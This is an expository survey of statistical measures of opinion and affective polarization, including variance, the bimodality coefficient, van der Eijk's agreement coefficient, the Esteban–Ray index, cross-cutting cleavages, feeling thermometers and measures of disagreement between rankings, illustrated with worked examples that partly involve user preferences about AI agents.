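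In Ginzburg's results for the United States, the variance of voters' positions on a left–right scale from 0 to 10 fell by about half a per cent between 2008 and 2012, which suggests little had changed. Ginzburg's score rose around every point to the right of 5 and fell around every point to the left of it. He concludes that a growing divide around right-of-centre positions offset a shrinking one on the left. But if most voters are near the middle, a slight leftward drift of the whole electorate would produce the same pattern. A drift in one direction can't easily explain the change after 2012, when the score rose around all points, most of all around 4.

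### Three camps on a two-camp scale

With three or more camps, these indices can stay the same through changes that most people would call important. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* gives the example of 20 people at 0, 60 at 0.5 and 20 at 1. In the simplest form of the measure, the effort is 0.20 per person. If the 60 all move to 0.9, close to the camp at 1, the effort is still 0.20, because their distance from the camp at 0 grows by as much as their distance from the camp at 1 shrinks. A large centre with a fringe on each side therefore gets the same score as a coalition of 80 facing an isolated minority of 20.

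Esteban and Ray found a related problem in Wolfson's index. They start with people spread evenly along a scale, divide the scale into equal intervals and move the people in each interval towards its centre. This turns a population without groups into one with several, so they expect polarization to rise. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the index is 0.167. Gathering people into two clusters raises it to 0.25, but three clusters lower it to 0.148. The middle cluster of the three forms around the median, which is the index's reference point for consensus, so its members move towards consensus. With an even number of clusters, none forms around the median, and the score rises.

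Someone who worries only about a contest between two blocs could accept the fall in the index, since a third camp in the middle may act as a buffer. But that camp might also join one side, and we can't tell from positions alone which will happen.

Replacing the average with another summary can make the measure worse. Alesina and Spolaore use the median distance from the median, which Esteban and Ray criticize because it is 0 for any two camps of unequal size. A population with 51 people at one end and 49 at the other would count as completely united.

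The simplest version has these blind spots, but its score has a unit. An Esteban–Ray score of 0.037 for Ten-way spread means little except in comparison with other scores. An effort of 0.28 means that members would have to move an average of 28 per cent of the length of the scale for everyone to agree. A researcher can compare that distance with how far people moved in an earlier negotiation, provided that equal steps on the scale represent equal changes of opinion.

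When α is above 1, the score weights each person's move by the size of their group, so it no longer measures how far people have to move. Yet Esteban and Ray's merging axiom holds only for α above 1. In the earlier example of that axiom, 20 people at 0.8 and 20 at 1 merge into one group at 0.9, while 60 people stay at 0. The average move is 0.36 before and after the merger, but at α = 2 and β = 1 the score doubles from 0.072 to 0.144.

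## Statistics used on opinion surveys

Political scientists mostly measure polarization with statistics they already used for other purposes. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, counted 322 articles on polarization published in eight political science journals since 2000, which used at least 20 different measures. Fifty-seven per cent of the articles used the difference between group averages, such as the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Another 14 per cent used the variance.

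### Variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean position *μ*:

Var = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)²

The variance equals half the average squared distance between two randomly drawn members, so it is closely related to the Greenberg index. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it ranks populations in the same order.

Squaring gives a few distant people a lot of influence. In Near-consensus the mean is 0.1, and the ten members at 1, a tenth of the population, contribute 0.081 of the total variance of 0.09, or nine-tenths. That total is nine times the 0.01 for Two moderate camps. Ten-way spread scores 0.10, almost the same as Near-consensus, and Two extreme camps scores 0.25.

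Lee and Sobel object that the variance, like the inequality measures Esteban and Ray criticized, falls when people on one side of an issue move closer together. Suppose 100 people are spread evenly over ten equally spaced positions from 0 to 1. If the lower and upper halves each gather at their own average position, the variance drops from 0.10 to 0.08. A falling variance in a survey can therefore mean either that people are converging or that they are forming blocs.

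Some researchers have therefore added the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It reaches its minimum of 1 when half the population is at each of two points. But as Koudenburg and colleagues point out, the two points can be anywhere, so a population split between "strongly disagree" and "neutral" has the same kurtosis as one split between the two ends of the scale. The kurtosis also rises quickly as the camps become more unequal. It is 8.1 for Near-consensus, even though that population has two peaks and nobody in between.

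### Sarle's bimodality coefficient

Warren Sarle's coefficient, which comes from the manual of the statistics program SAS, corrects the kurtosis for unequal camps:

*BC* = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The bimodality coefficient is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the distribution's tails are. A perfectly flat distribution has a bimodality coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.556, and researchers usually take anything higher as a sign of two or more peaks.

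The correction goes too far, because it gives every population split between two points the same score. If a share *p* is at one point and *q* = 1 − *p* is at the other, the squared skewness is 1/(*pq*) − 4 and the kurtosis is 1/(*pq*) − 3. The squared skewness plus 1 therefore equals the kurtosis, and the coefficient, which divides the former by the latter, is always exactly 1. Near-consensus, Two extreme camps and Two moderate camps all get this score, which is the highest possible, and so would a population with 99 people at one point and one person at the next.

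An even split of a hundred people across ten answers scores 0.56, just above the threshold, although it has no peaks. With the formula's small-sample correction, the score is 0.54, below the threshold.

### Van der Eijk's agreement coefficient

Cees van der Eijk designed his coefficient, *A*, in 2001 for survey questions with ordered answers. The calculation slices a bar chart of the answers into horizontal layers, so that within a layer every category is either empty or holds the same number of people. Each layer gets a score:

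*A* = *U* × (1 − (*S* − 1)/(*K* − 1))

*K* is the number of categories on the scale and *S* the number that are filled in the layer. The factor *U* is 1 if the filled categories have no gap between them. Otherwise it depends on every set of three categories, in order, of which two are filled and one is empty. If the empty one is on the outside, the set fits a single peak (*TU* counts these), and if it is in the middle, the set doesn't (*TDU*):

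*U* = ((*K* − 2)*TU* − (*K* − 1)*TDU*) / ((*K* − 2)(*TU* + *TDU*))

The documentation of agrmt, a software package for such measures, works through van der Eijk's example of 1,000 answers on a seven-point scale. One layer has 160 people, half at point 3 and half at point 5. Four sets of three scale points fit a single peak and one doesn't, so *U* is 0.56 and the layer scores 0.47. If the two halves had been at neighbouring points, the layer would have scored 0.83. The final coefficient is 0.61, the average of the layer scores weighted by the number of people in each layer.

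The result is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when every answer is equally common and −1 when half the people are at each end. In a near-consensus with ten people at each end and eighty at 0, the responses split into two layers. The first contains the twenty people at the ends and scores −1, and the second contains the eighty at 0 and scores 1. Weighting each score by its layer's share of people gives 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

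| Test population | Variance | Bimodality coefficient | Van der Eijk's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 0.09 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two extreme camps | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| Two moderate camps | 0.01 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Ten-way spread | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0 |

The last column looks the most reasonable, but the 0.65 for Two moderate camps assumes ten equal categories. With five categories the score is 0.75, and with three it is 1 because both camps fall into the middle category and so count as agreeing.

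A score near 0 is also hard to interpret. When every respondent picks one of the two extreme answers, the coefficient is 1 − 4*q*, where *q* is the share in the smaller group. A 75–25 split between the extremes therefore scores 0, the same as an even spread over the whole scale.

### What happens on real data

*Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five measures on artificial data and then on YouTube comments. In the artificial data, the bimodality coefficient classified a distribution with one peak and a long tail as strongly bimodal, because the tail made it skewed. Van der Eijk's coefficient classified a distribution with two visible peaks as polarized, but not another whose two visible peaks were closer together, which may be a weakness or a strength.

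The YouTube data consist of 76 million comments on videos that American news channels posted between January and August 2020. Di Martino and colleagues scored each user's political leaning from −1 (left) to 1 (right) by averaging the leanings of the channels the user commented on. They then measured polarization among the commenters on each of 117,457 videos. The comment sections were polarized in 78 per cent of cases according to the bimodality coefficient, but in only 1 per cent according to van der Eijk's coefficient. Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether the data depart from a single peak by more than chance would explain, showed a significant departure in 3 per cent.

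The low figures are probably closer to the truth, but by less than it appears. Some sections had only five eligible commenters, and a significance test on five people will rarely detect two peaks. But a peak-counting algorithm found a single peak in 87 per cent of the sections with at least 50 eligible commenters. The scoring of users is a bigger worry, because someone who comments mostly under left-leaning channels counts as left-leaning. Those channels' comment sections therefore fill up with left-leaning users almost by definition.

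Mehlhaff takes a different approach and starts from groups, either known ones such as parties or ones that a clustering algorithm finds. His cluster-polarization coefficient is the share of the total variation that lies between the groups:

*CPC* = 1 − (variation within groups) / (total variation)

Both variations are sums of squared distances, the first from each group's own mean and the second from the overall mean. There is also a correction for small samples. Because the formula uses ordinary distances, it works with several issues at once.

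He tested it on four artificial populations with two clusters each. As he intended, tightening two loose clusters about 4 units apart raised the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.94, even though the variance fell by half. Two loose clusters about 10 units apart scored only 0.86, less than the tight pair, which was much closer together. The coefficient measures how cleanly the groups separate relative to their width, so it is a poor measure of the distance between them. All three of the two-point test populations score 1, as they did on the bimodality coefficient.

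The score also depends on the number of groups. A ten-way spread scores 0.76 if the researcher divides it into two halves and 1 if each position counts as a group. Mehlhaff warns that different clustering methods can produce different numbers of groups, particularly with several issues, and that this changes the score.

The cluster coefficient did better than the other measures on real party systems. In data on political elites in six Western countries, it ranked Spain as the most polarized, as did a benchmark based on experts' placements of the parties. The variance ranked the United States as the least polarized and Spain fairly low. For the US Congress, Mehlhaff compared each measure with how often legislators voted with their party. When he used two dimensions of legislators' positions, the variance correlated strongly and negatively with party-line voting in the Senate (−0.93). The cluster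 coefficient's correlation was positive but close to zero (0.09).

### Nine senses of one word

Much of this disagreement arises because the measures capture different things. Bramson and colleagues distinguish nine senses of polarization. The four that don't require groups are spread (the gap between the extremes), coverage (how much of the scale is occupied), dispersion (how far people are from the centre on average, with variance as one measure) and regionalization (the number of empty stretches between occupied ones). The other five are the number of groups, how little they overlap, how far apart their average positions are, how closely the members of each group agree, and how equal the groups are in size.

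Any of these can change while others stay the same. Near-consensus, Two extreme camps and Ten-way spread all have the maximum spread of 1. If the scale is divided into ten equal bins, the three two-point populations each occupy two bins, or a fifth of the scale, while Ten-way spread occupies all ten.

Largely the same team has published opposite answers on whether higher coverage means more polarization. *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) counts more coverage as more polarized because a greater variety of views makes convergence harder. Bramson and colleagues (2017) count less coverage as more polarized because people think of polarized factions as holding narrow, tightly packed sets of beliefs. Among the test populations, ten-way spread is the most polarized under the first rule and the least polarized under the second. Both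 reasons are sensible, so a paper that reports "polarization as coverage" has to state the direction.

### Asking the experts

"Polarization" has many senses, and Koudenburg and colleagues designed their 15-chart test to find out how specialists use the word. They emailed 294 people who had published on polarization, and 60 took part, 47 of them political scientists. The researchers dropped two raters, one of whom had given every chart between 0 and 4 points out of 100.

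Their own index is a weighted count of pairs of people on opposite sides of neutral:

*P* = 1.07 *f*₂ + 1.35 *f*₃ + 1.98 *f*₄

Here *f*₂ is the percentage of pairs in which one answer is "disagree" and the other is "agree", *f*₃ is the percentage three points apart, and *f*₄ is the percentage at opposite ends of the scale. The weight 1.98 gives an even split between the two ends a score of 100, and the other two weights were chosen because they best reproduced the average ratings.

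In 2026, *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* reused the ratings to compare rankings instead of scores. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of chart pairs that an index and the experts put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Index | Typical error in points out of 100 | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Koudenburg and colleagues' index | 7.6 | – |
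| Van der Eijk's coefficient | 11.4 | 0.67 |
| Esteban–Ray index | 14.3 (α = 1) | 0.89 (α = 0.8) |
| Standard deviation | 27.9 | – |
| Effort to consensus (α = 2, β = 1.15) | – | 0.89 |

Fifteen charts make 105 pairs, so a correlation of 0.89 means that about 99 pairs were in the experts' order. For van der Eijk's coefficient, the number was about 88.

Van der Eijk's coefficient has a lower error than the Esteban–Ray index but ranks the charts less accurately. The difference in error is partly due to units. Raw Esteban–Ray scores have no fixed maximum, and at α = 0 they ranged from 61 to 190 on these charts, which guarantees a large error on a 100-point scale. Ranking avoids this problem and is the better test for someone who only wants to know which of two populations is more polarized. The Esteban–Ray result still depends on α, and its correlation drops to 0.52 at α = 1.6.

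Neither of the two top indices, both at 0.89, has had a fair test, though. The effort index's two parameters come from a search over these same 15 charts. Koudenburg and colleagues did test their index on charts left out of the fitting, and its error rose from 7.6 to 9.6, still the lowest of those they compared. But leaving out a single chart could lower the weight on *f*₂ from 1.07 to 0.63, so 15 charts don't determine the formula very well. The 2026 paper also compared the indices on every possible set of answers from 100 people to a five-point question (about 2.3 million, counting mirror images once). On these sets, Koudenburg and colleagues' index had a rank correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7 with most of the others.

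One reason is that their index gives 0 whenever one side of the scale is empty. A population with 10 per cent neutral, 40 per cent agreeing and 50 per cent strongly agreeing gets the same score as a unanimous one. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* calls this a significant limitation. The result is reasonable for detecting opposing camps but poor for measuring how much is left to negotiate.

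Even a perfect match with the experts' ratings would be weaker evidence than the civil war studies provide. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol compared their index with the occurrence of wars, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the formula, so the index could have failed. The comparison with experts can't show that a rating is wrong, because the ratings are the standard. The ratings also aren't independent of the formulas. Some of the experts explained their judgments by referring to bimodality and kurtosis, so an index can do well by resembling the statistics they had learned. Koudenburg and colleagues hope that their index will predict which issues lead to conflict, but their study contains no data on conflict. The ratings can still show whether a formula fits the way researchers use the word "polarization".

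### Answers are not distances

All these calculations use numbers, but most survey respondents choose labels such as "agree" or "strongly agree", which the researcher codes as 4 and 5. The researcher can't tell from the data whether the step between those two answers is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree".

The numbers assigned to survey answers can affect which of two populations appears more divided. Suppose half of one population disagrees with a statement and half agrees, while half of another is neutral and half strongly agrees. With the usual codes from 1 to 5, both have a variance of 1. If "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" are instead coded as −1, 0 and 1, the first population still has a variance of 1, but the second's variance depends on the code for "strongly agree". A code of 1.5 gives a variance of 0.56, which makes the second population less divided than the first,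 while a code of 3 gives 2.25, which makes it more divided.

Lee and Sobel suggest estimating the distances between answers with a statistical model, which assumes that people have positions on a continuous scale and that each answer covers a stretch of it. The estimates are reliable only if those assumptions hold. The alternative is a measure that uses only the order of the answers, like Foster and Wolfson's comparison of intervals around the median, which leaves many pairs of distributions unranked. *A nonparametric entropy-based measure of mass political polarization* (Bao and Gill, 2024) also proposes a measure designed for ordered answers.

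The number of answer options also affects the result. On a five-point question, the members of Two moderate camps might all choose "neutral", since 0.4 and 0.6 are both closer to the midpoint than to the next option. Koudenburg and colleagues' index is then 0, but it is 54 if they choose "disagree" and "agree" according to which way they lean.

People also use the same scale differently. The rater who never went above 4 out of 100 may have misunderstood the task, as Koudenburg and colleagues assumed, or may have had a very demanding idea of polarization. In 1977 the political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey proposed a correction that is still in use. Respondents place themselves on a scale and also place several parties or candidates. Since the parties are the same for everyone, differences in where people put them reveal how each person uses the scale. The model is

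reported placement = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ × (true position + error)

where *a*ᵢ is how far respondent *i* shifts the scale and *b*ᵢ is how much they stretch it. Once the researcher has estimated both from the party placements, the same formula in reverse gives the respondent's own position.

Suppose two parties really stand at 0.3 and 0.7. One respondent places them correctly and places herself at 0.6. Another places them at 0.1 and 0.9 and himself at 0.7. He doubles every distance from the midpoint, 0.5, and correcting for this moves him to 0.6, so the two respondents hold the same view. If everyone in the "Two moderate camps" example stretched the scale as he does, the camps would appear at 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, and the measured variance would be four times too high.

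The correction assumes that people see the parties in roughly the same places and differ only in how they report them. But partisans who dislike the other side may actually see it as more extreme than it is. The model treats this as stretching of the response scale and moves their own positions towards the middle, which can hide some of the extremity the survey was meant to measure.

### Questions that make or hide a divide

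A yes-or-no question can exaggerate division by making Ten-way spread look the same as Two extreme camps. Splitting a scale at its midpoint can have the same effect. Koudenburg and colleagues cite this problem as a known criticism of studies that measure polarization by how evenly a population splits on yes-or-no questions.

The threshold used in a question is just as important. Suppose every user has a limit above which an AI agent must ask before spending money, and these limits are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. When users are asked whether the agent should check before spending $500, they split evenly, and fractionalization is 0.50. When the same users are asked about $50, 95 per cent give the same answer, and fractionalization is about 0.10.

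Measured polarization also depends on which topics a survey covers. According to Lee and Sobel, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson looked for growing polarization in American surveys from the early 1970s to 1994 and found it only on abortion. A survey that asked mostly about abortion would therefore have suggested that polarization was growing more generally. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) found in the World and European Values Surveys that disagreement over cultural issues is the main source of issue polarization around the world, so a questionnaire about taxes and pensions would miss much of it. They also found that culturally conservative clusters contain most of the population in less developed countries, while the clusters in more developed countries are closer to equal in size. The same cultural questions can therefore produce a lopsided majority in one country and an even split in another.

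## Divisions across many issues and hostility between groups

A survey usually covers many issues. If a researcher measures polarization on each question separately and averages the scores, the average doesn't show whether the same people oppose each other on every issue.

Suppose 100 users say whether their AI agent must ask before it spends money and whether it may remember earlier conversations. Both questions split the users 50–50. In one population, everyone who wants to be asked also opposes memory, and everyone else holds the opposite view on both questions, so the users form two blocs of 50 that disagree on both. In another population, users' views on spending are unrelated to their views on memory. This gives four groups of 25, and two users who disagree about spending have an even chance of agreeing about memory.

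On each question, both populations have a fractionalization of 0.50, a Reynal-Querol score of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Averaging single-issue scores therefore cannot distinguish them, whether the issues are survey questions or the problem areas of a misalignment score. Some indices can distinguish the populations when they use both answers together, but others still cannot. In the table, the distance between two users is the share of questions on which they disagree.

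| Calculated from both answers | Two blocs | Four overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fractionalization | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Greenberg index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Esteban–Ray index (α = 1) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Variance of users' average answers | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Fractionalization is higher for the four groups only because there are more of them. The Greenberg index is the same for both populations because the average distance over both questions is the average of the two single-question distances. The Esteban–Ray index is lower for the four groups because each user shares a full set of views with half as many people.

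*Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) uses a similar example and extends it to four issues. If opinions on each issue have a variance of 1 and any two issues have a correlation of *r*, the variance of people's average positions is (1 + 3*r*)/4. This variance rises from 0.25 when the issues are uncorrelated to 1 when they are perfectly correlated, even though the spread of opinion on each issue stays the same.

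Averaging a person's positions requires the researcher to decide which answers belong together. Reversing the scale for the memory question would give every member of both blocs an average of 0.5, so the variance of the averages would be 0. Baldassarri and Gelman ordered the answers to their questions from liberal to conservative, but answers to new questions about AI agents may have no familiar order.

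### Constraint and consolidation

Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, explain its importance by imagining a country where everyone holds extreme views but flips a coin on each issue to pick a side. Each issue would be as polarized as possible, yet nobody could organize a movement around more than a narrow cause. They expect such a country to have gridlock but not civil strife.

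They measure constraint with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that researchers normally use to check whether several questions measure the same thing. For *k* questions,

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

In the two-bloc population, each question has a variance of 0.25 and the total score, which is 0 or 2, has a variance of 1. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.5/1) = 1. With four overlapping groups, the total score has a variance of 0.5, and alpha is 0.

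DiMaggio and colleagues also study consolidation, which is how closely opinions match a group identity such as race, religion or party. They compare the groups' average opinions and use kurtosis to check whether each group is united, since an internally split group will struggle to mobilize against another.

Their data come from two long-running American surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Election Study, and cover the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. Overall constraint across the social issues did not rise. Differences by age, education, race and religion mostly shrank or held steady, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart on 10 of 18 measures. The significance threshold for these trends was a lenient 10 per cent, but chance alone would be expected to produce only about two significant trends in 18.

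In the 1970s Republicans were less opposed to abortion than Democrats, but the parties switched places in the mid-1980s and then moved further apart. Republicans also became more divided among themselves, which can't be seen by comparing party averages. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, repeated the earlier analysis with newer surveys and again found little evidence of general polarization.

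### Sorting into parties

Opinions can become more closely tied to party without becoming more closely tied to one another. Suppose the four overlapping groups start out evenly split between two parties. Then everyone who wants to be asked and opposes memory joins one party, everyone with the opposite views joins the other, and the two remaining groups stay evenly split. On each question, three-quarters of each party's members now hold the same view. The correlation between party and opinion has risen from 0 to 0.5, but the correlation between answers to the two questions is still 0 because nobody has changed their mind.

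Baldassarri and Gelman studied 47 issues in the U.S. National Election Study from 1972 to 2004. The correlation between people's positions on an issue and their party identification rose by an average of 0.05 per decade, and by 0.08 for moral issues, while the correlation between positions on pairs of issues rose by only 0.02. They concluded that the parties had moved apart and that voters had become better at choosing the party that matched their views. Even in 2004, only 6 per cent of respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative and took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health policy.

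The low correlations could have causes other than balanced, cross-cutting interests. Baldassarri and Gelman point out that many people take little interest in politics and so have loosely connected opinions. Answers to single questions are also noisy, and combining several questions on each subject gives higher correlations between subjects. The trend also differed by income, with the richest third of the population becoming more consistent on civil rights and moral issues while the poorest third changed much less.

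### Divisions that cut across each other

Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, proposes a score for how far two divisions, such as language and religion, cut across each other. It compares the number of people observed in each combination of groups, *O*, with the number expected if the divisions were unrelated, *E*:

cross-cuttingness = 1 − √[Σ((*O* − *E*)²/*E*) / (*nm*)]

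Here *n* is the number of people, and *m* is one less than the number of groups in whichever division has fewer. In the example with two questions, *E* is 25 for each combination of answers. With two blocs, the four combinations contain 50, 0, 0 and 50 people, so each combination adds 25²/25 = 25 to the sum. The sum and *nm* are both 100, so the score is 0. The four overlapping groups score 1.

Selway calculates that the score for language and religion in Switzerland is 0.70, close to the world average of 0.72. German and French speakers both include many Protestants and many Catholics, but nearly all Italian speakers are Catholic. Religious ties across language groups may have helped to keep Switzerland peaceful, but the country isn't unusual by this measure.

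A country can score high without having two substantial divisions. Latin America averages 0.99 because Catholicism is so dominant that most ethnic groups share it. A shared religion may well hold a country together, but sharing one is different from having many Protestants and Catholics in every ethnic group.

Cross-cutting also affects the link between diversity and economic growth that Easterly and Levine reported. In Selway's analysis, ethnic fractionalization had no significant effect on growth in countries where ethnicity and religion strongly cut across each other. However, the cross-cutting score handles only two divisions at a time. It also treats both divisions as equally important and all groups within each as equally far apart.

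### Measuring hostility

People's opinions, even on many issues, don't show how they feel about those who disagree with them. Affective polarization is dislike or distrust between members of opposing political groups, and researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer". Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?* quotes the wording from the American election survey, in which ratings above 50 degrees mean the respondent feels warm towards someone, ratings below 50 mean they don't feel favorable towards that person, and 50 means neither.

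With two parties, the usual score is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other. Someone who rates their own party 90 and the other 30 gets a score of 60, the same as someone who rates them 60 and 0, although only the second person completely rejects the other party.

Countries with many parties need a different formula. Wagner, in *Affective polarization in multiparty systems*, measures how widely a person's ratings are spread:

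spread = √[Σ *v*ₚ(*r*ₚ − *r̄*)²]

Here *r*ₚ is the person's rating of party *p*, *v*ₚ is the party's vote share, and *r̄* is the person's average rating, weighted by vote share. *'Fear and loathing across party lines' (also) in Europe* (Reiljan, 2019) instead uses an index that averages the gaps between a person's rating of their own party and their rating of each other party, giving larger parties more weight.

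These measures can differ on who is more polarized. In the table, both voters support party A and rate the parties on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Voter | Party A (40% of votes) | Party B (40%) | Party C (20%) | Wagner's spread | Reiljan's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Ana likes both large parties and hates the small one, while Ben is lukewarm about every party except his own. Wagner's measure has the advantage of scoring people who support no party, but it gives 0 to someone who hates every party equally.

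Wagner's measure also fell in the United States between 2012 and 2016, although dislike of the other party grew. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* (2024) explains that people's warmth towards their own party fell by more than this dislike grew. It is therefore better to look at the two ratings separately when studying hostility, as *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* does.

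In a country with a dozen parties, asking about every one can exhaust respondents. *Measuring affective polarization in multiparty systems* (2025) compared short versions of Wagner's measure with the full version in 39 countries. Asking about three to five parties was enough, provided that they differed in ideology and together represented much of the electorate. In the Netherlands, the worst set of four parties consisted of small ones with similar ideologies.

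### Hostility without much disagreement

Hostility doesn't simply follow from disagreement, so a feeling thermometer can add information that an index of opinions lacks. According to *‘Them’ without ‘us’*, a study of Brazil, research comparing countries has found only weak links between ideological and affective polarization. Sorting may be part of the reason, since two parties can be only moderately far apart and still disagree on nearly everything. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) notes that researchers increasingly recognize that strong partisanship doesn't inevitably lead to hostility towards the other party.

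Some hostility may rest on mistaken beliefs about the other side. In June 1995, 86 per cent of Americans agreed that they had once had more in common and shared more values. Yet DiMaggio and colleagues found that differences between most social groups had been shrinking, which suggests that the public overestimated how divided the country had become. The comparison is loose, because "once" could refer to any period and values cover more than the surveyed issues.

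*Seeing Red* reports from earlier research that people who identify strongly with a party see larger differences between the parties than others do. Strong and weak partisans are judging the same parties, so they can't all be right. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* offers a model of how such errors could arise. In the model, as opinions within a group become more alike, its members see opinions in the wider population as farther apart. Applied to German opinions on climate change, the model gives levels of perceived polarization that differ between groups and change over time.

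An index of actual positions can't detect such errors. Suppose each camp in the "Two moderate camps" example believes the other stands at the far end of the scale. Members then think the camps are 0.6 apart, three times the real distance of 0.2, but every index calculated from their positions stays the same. A researcher can detect the mistake by asking people where they think the other side stands and comparing the answers with where its members place themselves.

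### What a thermometer measures

Respondents who rate a party may be thinking of its politicians rather than its voters. Reiljan, Garzia and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of Affective Polarization toward Parties and Leaders across the Democratic World*, cite American studies in which people mostly had top politicians in mind. They compared feelings about parties with feelings about party leaders in 40 democracies. The two were strongly correlated, but polarization was generally lower over leaders than over parties, and it was significantly higher only in the United States. Party ratings therefore don't measure only feelings about leaders.

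People who dislike a party don't necessarily dislike its voters as much, as *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* notes, citing *Vertical vs horizontal affective polarization* by Areal and Harteveld (2024). A low rating for a party is therefore poor evidence that someone would avoid a neighbor who votes for it. Critics also argue that party ratings can fail to separate dislike of one party from dislike of politics in general.

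How a survey is run can also affect the ratings. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (2023) examines whether the American election survey overstates hostility. The survey might attract too many strong partisans, or the strong partisans who take part might be unusually hostile. Its political questions might make people feel more partisan, and changes in method, such as a move from interviews to online forms, might alter the answers.

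A cold thermometer rating may not reflect a strong emotion. *Fear and Loathing?* asked 4,794 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom which of 15 emotions they felt towards voters of their own and other parties. Fear was rare, anger was moderately common and positive emotions were surprisingly common. Researchers looking for deeper hostility often ask about social distance, such as how comfortable respondents would be if their child married a supporter of the other party. These questions give lower scores than thermometers.

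*Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* supports the use of feeling thermometers by citing Israeli research in which ratings of party supporters overlapped strongly with social distance and with discrimination in economic games. This is good evidence for thermometer questions about supporters, but weaker evidence for questions about the parties themselves.

The paper's survey of 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands suggests that measures of affective polarization aren't interchangeable. People who disliked other parties or wanted social distance from their voters were less satisfied with democracy. The gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other side was not linked to satisfaction, but people with a larger gap were more likely to say they would vote. A researcher who used only the gap could conclude that affective polarization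 is harmless or even healthy.

### One-way hostility

Hostility can also be one-sided, which an average doesn't show. If two camps of equal size rate each other at 30 degrees, the average rating of opponents is 30. The average is also 30 if one camp rates the other at 10 and the other rates it at a neutral 50. An average over pairs has the form Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*h*ᵢⱼ, where *h*ᵢⱼ is how hostile group *i* is towards group *j*. Since *h*ᵢⱼ and *h*ⱼᵢ have the same weight, only their sum affects the result.

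In the Esteban–Ray index, one of two groups can feel more antagonism towards the other only if it is larger, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. The index therefore can't represent a small group that hates a large one without being hated back. In many European countries, much of the hostility is towards or from the radical right, and a national average doesn't show how much is in each direction. In a population of people and AI agents, people may distrust agents that aren't hostile to them. A table of how each group rates every other group would show the direction of hostility.

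## Disagreement between rankings

AI developers usually collect people's preferences as comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes datasets of these choices as the main basis for making models serve users with conflicting preferences. If a rater compares enough answers and chooses consistently, the choices form a ranking of the answers.

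A ranking shows that someone puts answer *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, but not how much better they think *a* is. Unlike positions on a scale, rankings have no mean from which to calculate a variance. Measures of disagreement between rankings come mostly from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

### Swap distance

The swap distance, or Kendall distance, between two rankings is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one into the other. It equals the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. From *abc* (*a* first, *c* last), *bac* and *acb* are one swap away, *bca* and *cab* are two, and the reverse, *cba*, is three. With *m* options, the largest possible distance is *m*(*m* − 1)/2, which is 3 for three options and 28 for eight.

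Two small populations show what this distance can and can't measure. In "Opposed rankings", half the people rank the options *abc* and half rank them *cba*. In "All six orders", each of the six possible rankings is equally common. The populations look very different, but both split 50–50 on every pair of options. In "All six orders", for example, *a* ranks above *b* in *abc*, *acb* and *cab*, and below it in the other three.

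Two randomly drawn people therefore have an even chance of disagreeing about each pair. With three pairs, their average swap distance is 1.5 in both populations, so a Greenberg index based on this distance is the same for both.

### An index built from pairs

Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015), in *Measuring polarization in preferences*, define polarization by adding up the disagreement over each pair. If *p*ₐᵦ is the share of people who rank *a* above *b*, and *p*ᵦₐ the share who do the opposite, the index is

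polarization = average over all pairs of 2 × min(*p*ₐᵦ, *p*ᵦₐ)

A pair contributes 1 if it splits the population evenly and 0 if everyone agrees. Both example populations score 1.

Can and colleagues prove that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Regularity.** Scores lie between 0 and 1. Unanimity scores 0, and an even split between a ranking and its reverse scores 1.
- **Neutrality.** Renaming the options doesn't change the score.
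- **Replication invariance.** Copying everyone the same number of times doesn't change the score.
- **Support independence.** When one person swaps two neighbouring options to side with the majority, the score changes by the same amount however large the majority is.

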